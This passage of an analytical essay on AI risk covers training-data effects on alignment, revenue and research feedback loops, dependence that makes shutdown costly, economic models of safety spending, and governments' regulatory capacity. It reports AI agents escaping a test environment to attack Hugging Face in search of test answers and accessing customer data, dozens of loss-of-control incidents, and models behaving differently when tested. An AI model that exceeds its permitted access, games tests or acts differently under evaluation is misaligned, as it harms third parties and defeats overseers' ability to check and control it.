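| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories of bad AI had a small effect, which disappeared on questions that the stories didn't cover. Adding stories of good AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to those questions. The comparison between the top two rows is the most relevant to people who write about AI risk, because it involves text that people wrote. But the filter removed general discussion of AI along with alarming discussion, so the comparison can't show that warnings caused the harm.

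The benefit of the good stories survived further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. After this further training, even the model trained on the bad stories did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away. They trained only one model of each kind, and their test, choosing between two written options, is much simpler than the work AI agents now do.

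OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers added the documents after the main training and then trained the model to reason, without any safety training. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the model that had read about good AI still did best and the one that had read about bad AI did worst, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two models mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as a model that had read neither set. When the models acted as agents, all three models' average scores were statistically indistinguishable.

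To explain the conversation results, OpenAI's researchers suggest that training a model on any text about alignment may matter more than whether the AI in the text behaves well. They caution that more data, or adding it earlier in training, might have had a stronger effect.

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that the effect probably isn't a major cause of real models' behaviour. The group published *AI 2027*, so it has an interest in the answer, but its reasons are sound, if limited. It points out that documents added in a separate stage of training, as in Anthropic's experiment, stand out more than the same documents scattered through a very large collection, and that even simple further training removed most of the effect. The first point doesn't apply to Tice and colleagues, who mixed their documents into the main training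 data, though at a much higher concentration than any single forecast would reach.

On this evidence, fear of corrupting future models is a weak reason to keep a warning about AI private. Developers worried about this can add stories of well-behaved AI to the training data. In the one experiment that tested both, adding such stories worked much better than removing stories of badly behaved AI.

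## How deployed AI changes the economy behind a risk estimate

A deployed AI system changes the economy as soon as customers pay for it and reorganise their work around it, whereas a forecast changes nothing until people read it. The hospital group's fees help its supplier train a more capable model, and its staff cuts make the current model harder to give up. Both effects tend to raise risk. The group could lower risk by spending some of the money it saves on checking drafts.

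### How revenue pays for the next model

A developer can spend its revenue on computing power, use that to train a more capable model, and sell the new model to more customers. Investors speed this up by paying now for revenue they expect later. This reinforcing feedback raises risk to the extent that more capable models are more dangerous. A fixed-world analysis of one model leaves out the later models that its sales help pay for.

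The strength of the loop depends on how much each round brings in compared with the last. If £1 billion of extra sales pays for improvements that bring in another £0.8 billion, which pays for improvements that bring in £0.64 billion, and so on, the rounds shrink towards zero and the extra sales total £5 billion. If each round brings in more than the last, growth continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips or electricity.

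Investors are already putting a great deal of money into AI companies. Anthropic's share offering in November came to about $81 billion (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier, but it made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Customers therefore covered a little under half of its costs, and funding for the rest depended on investors' expectations.

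Those expectations could change. By the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue had reportedly stayed at about $50 billion for two months, although the company says it is growing rapidly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had earlier attributed the apparent acceleration in AI revenue to Anthropic, and thought Anthropic's growth might slow once it caught up with OpenAI.

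Electricity physically limits the loop. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 for AI and ordinary computing combined, according to *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, 2026). The International Energy Agency projects about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase. It also expects slow grid connections and equipment shortages to hold back growth, so the 2030 figure depends on construction that may not happen.

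### AI research and the time left for safeguards

AI can also raise capability by doing some of the research. Between August and October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

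The doubling is a rough measurement. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The 80% is a judgment that outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. New methods can also speed up progress without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

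Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, and AI research improves only the methods, so they might have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power doesn't change, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra estimates, with a wide margin of error, that doubling the pace of progress now would require researchers to speed up about tenfold.

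Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with this. But self-reports vary a lot. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents typically thought AI had made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt that even those gains were so large.

The AI Futures Project used METR's findings to make a forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI in proportional terms gives about the same figure (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given such a speed-up a less than 4% chance of happening by November.

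Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027 AI will probably become good enough that a company would choose it, with no human researchers, over the world's best human researchers without AI. Their simpler extrapolations, based on a short trend, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Their forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the same article urges companies to slow down, so the forecast will be wrong if companies take that advice.

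Risk analysts mainly need to know whether safeguards can keep up with capabilities. Suppose a dangerous capability is 18 months away at the old pace, and its developer needs 12 months to build and test protections. If capability research doubles in speed, the capability arrives after nine months, three months before the protections. To finish in time, the developer would have to do the safety work at least a third faster. AI can help with that too, but some of the work, such as watching how a safeguard performs in use, takes time however good the tools are.

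Reassessments also go out of date sooner. When progress is twice as fast, the six months that can pass between Anthropic's risk reports bring as much progress as a year did before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company's August report that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, and Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it.

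### Why AI becomes harder to switch off

Many safety plans rely on withdrawing a model that turns out to be dangerous. Suppose testers discover a flaw in the hospital's model that might cause £50 million of harm. In the first year, the group could return to handwritten summaries for £2 million, so on cost alone it should switch the model off if the chance of that harm is above 4%. After three years, it would also have to rehire pharmacists and retrain doctors, bringing the cost to £12 million and the cutoff to 24%. A 10% chance of the harm would therefore justify switching the model off in the first year but not after three years.

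Dependence on AI tends to raise risk even if the model never gets worse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe two pressures that increase this dependence. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to rivals that don't. And once people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and employers have less reason to train them, which makes AI more likely to take over the task.

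The evidence for this is mostly indirect. METR began a new study of software developers' productivity in August 2025, but by February 2026 it considered the results unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part as they didn't want to do any of the work without AI (METR, 2026). METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which put some people off. Developers who don't want to work without AI may still be able to, but a manager who tried to withdraw it would face resistance.

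Forecasters have defined one milestone by a company's dependence on AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) predicts when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At that point, switching the AI off would hurt the company more than losing all its programmers, so a safety plan that relies on a shutdown would need strong grounds for expecting the company to carry it out.

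### Does a richer society buy more safety?

Economists have studied a possible balancing loop, in which AI makes people richer, so they spend more on protection. Their models differ on whether anything people do can affect the risk.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, takes the risk as given. Each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of human extinction. Society should keep using AI until consumption reaches the level c* at which

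v(c*) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and is about 6 in the United States. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, so society should continue until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

The time this takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should stop at once in either case. Jones made up the 1% and 2% for illustration, and acknowledges leaving out investment in AI safety.

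In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) puts that investment in. The risk is now a single gamble over about ten years:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

δ₀ is the risk with no safety spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, x is spending per person, N is the number of people, and α is how well the spending works. In the main example, δ₀ is 1%, money can remove half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which by this formula lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%.

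Spending so much for a third of a percentage point seems worthwhile because US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding even a small chance of everyone's death is worth a great deal. The best amount to spend also depends heavily on φ and α, which nobody has measured, and it would be zero if spending couldn't reduce the risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, follow the response over centuries. In their main model the yearly risk is

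δ = δ̄A^α x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is now the share of potential consumption that people actually enjoy, and δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale. They give up the rest, 1 − x, for safety. The exponents α and β set how strongly the risk responds to technology and to this sacrifice. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the risk if x stays the same. If people instead keep their old standard of living and put the whole gain into safety, x halves and the risk falls to half its original level.

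A planner who weighs consumption against survival gives up no consumption for safety while society is poor, so the risk rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety and the risk eventually falls. It falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, γ is 1.5 and today's risk is about 0.1% a year. The risk peaks in roughly 25 years, and humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead along the same path would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten years of risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version of the work, concludes in its abstract that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically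 positive and may easily be high.

| Model | How risk is set | Key condition | What drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 2023 | A fixed probability each year | Stop when v(c*) = g/δ | How fast extra consumption loses value |
| Jones, 2025 | Falls with safety spending | Spend until a further dollar's benefit no longer exceeds its cost | The value of life and how well spending works |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Rises with technology, falls with sacrifice | Lasting survival requires γ > 1 | A planner who buys more safety as society gets richer |

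The last model gives the strongest reason to think that holding the world fixed overstates risk, but it assumes a planner who does what is best for society as a whole, while governments and companies compete. A commenter in the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich people are. If so, greater wealth could fund a faster race to develop that technology.

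The benefit of faster progress also depends on all technologies speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves independently of other technology. Speeding up the dangerous technology can then turn a chance of survival into certain catastrophe. They also find that if the danger comes from developing new technology, rather than from having it, going faster may raise or lower the risk.

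AI research looks closer to these unfavourable cases. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right, capability could change enormously within a year or two, whereas safety spending in the main example takes decades to make the risk start falling. The model in that example also uses the same number, A, for technology and for the consumption society can afford. But a developer might produce a dangerous system well before its benefits make voters or governments richer.

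### Workers, taxpayers and voters

People's influence over what society spends on safety may depend on their work. Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this gives people leverage they seldom notice. Suppose a strike costs a company £1 million a day. If AI can do 80% of the strikers' work, the strike costs £200,000 a day, and the company can hold out five times as long for the same loss. Its workers would have less power to win higher pay or to refuse to release an unsafe product.

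A government that relies on income taxes needs its citizens to work, which gives it a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. This is part of their wider argument that people could gradually lose control of the institutions they depend on.

One reply is that societies can redesign these arrangements. Citizens could own shares in AI companies, governments could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, and the right to vote needn't depend on having a job. Pensioners already have considerable political influence without working. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership and redistribution could keep citizens well off, but think citizens could still lose influence over what the economy produces.

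The reply is a good answer to the claim that people who lose their wages must also lose their power. It is weaker on timing, because citizens need political influence to win these changes, and they probably have more of it while employers and the tax system still depend on them. A law passed early could remain in force after that dependence ends, if later governments have reason to keep it.

So far, employment figures show little sign of such a shift. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Goldman also estimates that construction tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, though hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss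 of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

The count of layoffs attributed to AI could overstate or understate its effect on jobs. A company might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, while the count would miss jobs lost because a company stopped hiring juniors. Workers could also lose bargaining power even if employment stays high, if employers can credibly threaten to replace them.

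## How AI deployment changes governments' capacity to regulate it

Governments could offset many of AI's economic effects, for instance by taxing AI profits, but only if they can find out what AI systems do and make powerful companies comply. The spread of AI affects their ability to do both. It might overwhelm a regulator with thousands of AI-written complaints, or cause a scandal that persuades politicians to give the regulator more staff and stronger powers.

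### Five parts of governance capacity

Governance capacity is the ability to learn what AI systems do, decide on rules and enforce them. It has five parts, and a health regulator overseeing the hospital group that drafts its discharge summaries with AI would need all five.

| Part | What the regulator needs | How it could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reports of dangerous errors and of how many pharmacists check the drafts | The group reports only the errors that injured someone |
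| Expertise | Staff who can tell whether the error figures are sound | Its two AI specialists take jobs with the supplier |
| Speed | A decision before a new version replaces the one under review | Its inquiry takes two years |
| Legal authority | Power to inspect, to fine or to order a halt | The law covers medical devices, and the drafting tool doesn't count as one |
| Independence | Freedom to act against the interests of the group and its supplier | It analyses error reports with the supplier's own software |

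A serious weakness in one part of governance capacity can make the other parts nearly useless. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, note that a regulator can order a company to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether it has complied. They also distinguish the ability to govern from legitimacy, which justifies a government's authority. A dictatorship could have high governance capacity in the sense used here.

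### Why this is more than law lagging behind technology

Law can move more slowly than technology, as people often say, even if AI leaves institutions unchanged. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* gives the EU's AI Act as an example of this lag, since it took over three years to pass while AI kept advancing.

Governance capacity is endogenous to the extent that it would have been different if nobody had deployed the AI. Suppose developers release a new generation of models every six months and a legislature takes three years to pass a law, as it did before AI. Six generations come out before the law passes, but AI hasn't slowed the legislature. If AI-written letters then take up so much of legislators' time that the law takes four years, eight generations come out, but AI has caused only the extra year.

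Whether AI deployment changes a government's capacity to regulate it matters when the government is deciding whether to wait for better evidence. If deployment doesn't affect that capacity, waiting a year delays action by a year. If deployment reduces it, the government will also act more slowly once it decides to. If AI incidents increase it, waiting could leave the government better able to act, though the incidents will have harmed people in the meantime.

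### Do current AI systems already degrade institutions?

*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026), a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that AI can damage institutions even when every model behaves well. The February preprint describes government as a loop in which citizens send in votes, comments and complaints, institutions turn these into decisions, and the public reacts to the decisions. AI can flood the first stage and make the second too opaque for anyone to challenge, so that decisions no longer reflect what people wanted.

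One argument is that AI can flood governments with appeals and comments on proposed rules. Writing these used to take time, which kept the number within what officials could read and gave them a rough sign of how much each writer cared. With AI, a long, well-argued letter takes very little effort, so it is much weaker evidence that the writer cares. An official who still reads such a letter as a sign of strong feeling is making a fixed-world assumption. This can happen even if no letter is false or harmful, so testing a model's answers one at a time would not reveal the problem.

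The group's longer draft from March, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026), lists seven ways institutions could fail. AI could narrow public debate, strengthen people's existing beliefs, overwhelm officials with submissions, or produce false material faster than anyone can check it. Officials could come to rely on decisions that nobody can audit, governments could adopt developers' values along with their models, and citizens could lose bargaining power as AI replaces their work.

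The claim's strength varies between versions. The February preprint says these failures "can manifest" with current AI. The abstract of *Position: Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, the ICML version, drops the "can", and the March draft says all seven are already visible to varying degrees.

The examples in the drafts better support the cautious wording. Their main case of overload is Maricopa County, Arizona, where activists flooded election offices with records requests after the 2020 election, but those activists did not use AI. A fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering dates from March 2022, before general-purpose AI tools were widespread. The best example is from January 2024, when robocalls that used AI to imitate President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters and led to an investigation across several states. The robocalls show that AI can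 create work for officials, but one investigation is weak evidence of lasting damage.

### What the court records show

Better evidence comes from US federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases in which people represented themselves was about 11% for two decades, but had reached 16.8% by the 2025 fiscal year. They also counted the entries, such as motions and orders, that these self-represented cases added to court records in their first 180 days. By mid-2025, there were 158% more of these entries per court than before capable language models arrived.

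An AI-text detector run on 1,600 complaints flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026, with one false positive among 800 complaints that predated the technology.

Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise. Everyone gained access to the same tools at about the same time, so there is no group of courts without AI to compare with. But the rise is concentrated in areas such as consumer credit, where a complaint is mostly a well-organised account of what happened, and is essentially absent from patent cases, which need sustained expertise. A general increase in people's willingness to sue wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. *The New Pro Se*, a study of about 2.8 million filings, found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs rose from 11.33% to 16.94%, and that the increase remained after adjusting for earlier trends. The two studies cover many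 of the same cases, so they are not fully independent evidence.

AI has therefore probably increased the courts' workload, but it's unclear whether it has degraded the courts. Judges can't easily keep up with more cases, because only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships. But Shah and Levy found little change in the quality of self-represented cases, and they didn't test whether judges now make worse decisions. Some of the new litigants presumably have good claims that they couldn't previously afford to bring, and courts that hear those claims are doing more of their job, even if everyone waits longer.

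### Small increases and long letters

A small rise in requests can suddenly overload an office that is already near capacity. Suppose a records office can answer 100 requests a week and receives 95. If requests rise by 10%, to 104.5, the office falls behind by 4.5 a week and has a backlog of 234 after a year. If it had been receiving 80 a week, it could still keep up after the same rise.

Counting submissions can also understate the work of answering them. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report, says that Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom-of-information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above the previous peak. But an organisation of local-government lawyers said that most complaints to British councils were now ten times longer than before, and that the longest known one was about 200 pages. If the average request also took twice as long to answer,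 a 5% increase in requests would mean 110% more work.

These figures show the order of events, and AI may explain only part of what happened. Complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman rose by more than 50% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, attributed the rise to AI, housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights.

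A flood of messages can also distort a decision without slowing it. In June 2025, the air-quality authority for much of Southern California voted on fees to discourage gas furnaces and water heaters. It normally receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but a campaign using CiviClick, a platform marketed as AI-powered, sent more than 20,000 messages against the proposal. Staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and three of the five who replied said they knew nothing about the messages. The board rejected the proposal by seven votes to five.

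The headline of Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* is stronger than the evidence supports. Insiders thought the messages had almost certainly influenced the board, but nobody has established how the campaign used AI. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. The margin was two votes, so either the messages or the threat could have been decisive. Five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 messages were fake.

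Institutions respond to large volumes of AI-written submissions by making it harder to submit. Some British bodies now limit the length of complaints or require people to use a form. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that such barriers favour people with the time and skill to overcome them. Officials could instead filter out suspected AI text, but a filter strict enough to reduce the volume would also reject submissions from genuine citizens. The barriers may restore an agency's speed, but it will then hear less from some of the people it serves.

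### When overload makes regulators depend on others

An overloaded institution may stop checking what companies tell it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public database of software flaws, which security teams use to decide what to fix first. Reports of new flaws rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST (2026) said its analysts had added details to the entries for nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but were still falling behind. From April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every flaw promptly, and it no longer routinely gave its own severity score to a flaw if the submitting body had already supplied one.

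That body is often the company that makes the software. NIST saved time partly by relying more on other people's judgments, so its slowdown made it somewhat less independent. NIST did not name AI as the cause of the growth, which began before language models were in wide use, though AI tools that find flaws may have added to it since. Either way, the growth affects AI risk because the cyber-attack estimates described earlier depend on how quickly defenders fix flaws.

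Governments can also come to rely on AI suppliers for their tools. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that companies could gain leverage over agencies that consult the public through the companies' AI systems. Similarly, if the hospital regulator sorted complaints with a model from the hospital's supplier, banning that model would stop the regulator's own complaint sorting. The hospital faced a similar problem when switching off the drafting tool became expensive. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often it has changed a decision.

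### Salaries and lobbying

AI companies can also weaken regulators by hiring the people regulators need. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, report that the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. The share who went elsewhere, including to universities and governments, therefore fell from 79% to about 30%. For that group to stay the same size, the total number of new PhDs would have had to grow to about 2.6 times its 2004 level.

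The figures show where specialists went but not how many would have joined a regulator if companies had paid less. They also end two years before ChatGPT's release. However, the growth in AI revenue since then gives companies more money to outbid governments, which generally can't match their salaries.

AI companies and their investors can spend what they earn from AI on politics. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a US campaign group, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Such spending could create a feedback loop in which AI sales pay for lobbying, lobbying weakens the rules, and weaker rules allow more sales.

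The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies lobbied against it, and by the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, legislators had agreed to cut the maximum to $1 million. This sequence doesn't show that the lobbying caused the cut. California had passed a similar law with a $1 million limit in September, and Hochul may have wanted the two states to match. Some AI industry money also supports regulation, such as the $20 million that Anthropic gave to a pro-regulation group in February 2026.

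### New institutes and new tools

AI has also led governments to build capacity they would not otherwise have. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes how countries founded AI safety institutes to develop ways of testing AI and linked the institutes in an international network. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its institute.

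The case that AI caused the change is stronger here than for most of the harms, because a government would have no reason to found an institute for testing advanced AI if advanced AI did not exist. It is less certain how much capacity the institutes add. An institute that tests models only with developers' permission gains information and expertise but no legal authority, and developers could withdraw their permission. Rost (2026) adds in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access may not give testers the information they need, because some recent models behave differently in tests.

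Officials can use AI too. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and, by their own estimates, saved an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, enough to absorb Transport for London's 5% rise in requests but far too little if each request takes twice as long. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings had made staff more productive.

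Tools designed for one task may do better. Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies, which would directly address the problem of length. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that a biased sorting tool would determine whose complaints officials take seriously. People still have to check the tool's work, and using AI can weaken the skills they need to do so.

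### Laws that wait for a disaster

Disasters have often given regulators new powers. In 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people in the United States. The following year, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Rost rates the Food and Drug Administration's accountability arrangements for AI medical devices as "strong", partly because the agency can order recalls and withdraw a device's authorisation.

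But reformers had put a bill before Congress in 1933, four years before the poisonings. The disaster strengthened the law they were already working on and helped it pass. Without the earlier bill, Congress might have taken longer to pass a law or written a worse one. Crediting the whole law to the disaster would exaggerate how much capacity a disaster creates on its own.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the laws of 2026

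In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what it thought was an isolated environment. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, and said they had accessed five customer datasets.

Several governments were working on AI rules that year, but only some of their actions were responses to the break-in.

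| Date | Action | Response to the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | No |
| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs a law requiring audits | Probably not |
| September 2026 | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announces an investigation of OpenAI | Yes |
| October 2026 | Politico publishes an AI bill that Anthropic has been circulating in Congress | Unclear |
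| November 2026 | California sues OpenAI | Yes |

The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Illinois law will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first for a state. The Illinois governor signed the law in the month of the break-in, but legislators had probably passed it before the break-in, since their session normally ends in May.

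Neither state would have written its law if nobody had built AI systems, so both laws are responses to AI in general. Whether they count as endogenous depends on what the analyst is assessing. In an estimate of the risk from AI since 2022, the laws are part of the world's response. If the analyst is assessing a company's decision in December 2026 about whether to release one more model, they belong in the baseline, because they will apply whatever the company does.

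### What California's lawsuit adds

The link between the break-in and California's lawsuit is unusually clear. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta began investigating after the attack, which is central to the complaint. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Bonta's office served a subpoena 71 days later, and California sued on 16 November, 118 days after the disclosure. That is slow compared with AI releases but much faster than passing a law.

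The investigation also gave the state information about OpenAI's incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state's information was still incomplete. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of every incident it knew of and of answering subpoenas mostly with public material.

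OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson said the suit singles OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also said OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

The suit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and gave California no new legal authority. The fine for an unfair practice is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit, the fines would total $400,000, which OpenAI earns in about four minutes at its reported annual revenue of $50 billion. A court might count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. California is also asking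 the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. Either order could matter much more than the fines.

### A bill written by a company

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), Anthropic's bill would give the federal government new authority to block a model, but only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said that wording was imprecise and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

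Politico published it three months after the break-in, but the timing doesn't show that the break-in prompted it. The bill is clearer evidence about independence. A company that knows the technology well can give legislators useful expertise and also set the starting point for negotiations over its own regulation, and it would probably do both at once. Comparing the final law with the company's draft wouldn't fully separate the two effects, since legislators might keep a clause either because it was good or because they had no expert who could suggest a better one.

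### Can an analyst measure governance capacity?

Several indices rank countries' AI policies, but they mostly record whether policies and institutions exist. For example, one measure in the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) covers both planned and working ways for civil society groups to take part in a government's AI policy. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) acknowledges that its indicators describe conditions that make correction possible but do not measure whether a correction works. Xavier (2026) gives a similar warning in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* about indicators such as those in an index from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

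Rost comes closer to measuring how arrangements perform, rating six of them from "failing" to "strong" on six qualities, including accountability and the power to correct or halt a system. But one person made all 36 ratings. The arrangements for the most capable AI also tended to have weaker designs, so the sample can't show, as Rost notes, whether advanced AI is harder to govern or whether governments and companies have built worse institutions for it.

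A single score for governance capacity would be hard to use in a risk model because it wouldn't show which step towards harm had become more likely. An analyst could estimate the parts separately. Suppose a regulator stops a dangerous system only if it learns of the danger, understands it, acts in time, has the legal power and is willing to use it. The regulator's chance of success is then the product of the probabilities of each step, given the earlier ones.

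| Situation | Learns | Understands | In time | Has power | Willing | Stops the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before wide use of AI | 60% | 80% | 70% | 90% | 90% | 27% |
| After a flood of complaints | 60% | 80% | 35% | 90% | 90% | 14% |
| After the flood and a new reporting law | 90% | 80% | 35% | 90% | 90% | 20% |

These invented numbers illustrate how AI could both damage governments' capacity to regulate it and help rebuild that capacity. A fixed-world analysis would use 27% throughout. An analyst who counted only the new law would expect 41%, which would be badly wrong if the flood had also happened.

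Analysts can estimate some of the real values. Court records and agency backlogs show how regulatory speed changes, and analysts can compare a company's public reports with what it later tells investigators to estimate roughly how much information the public lacked. Legal authority can mostly be determined by reading the law, though courts may rule unexpectedly. Expertise is harder to measure, because counting a regulator's specialists doesn't show whether they can understand the next model.

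Regulators' independence is probably the hardest to estimate, because a regulator that gives in to a company may leave no record of the order it decided not to issue. The analyst could try high and low values and see whether the decision about the AI system changes. If it does, the decision depends on a judgment about politics that can't be settled by testing the model.

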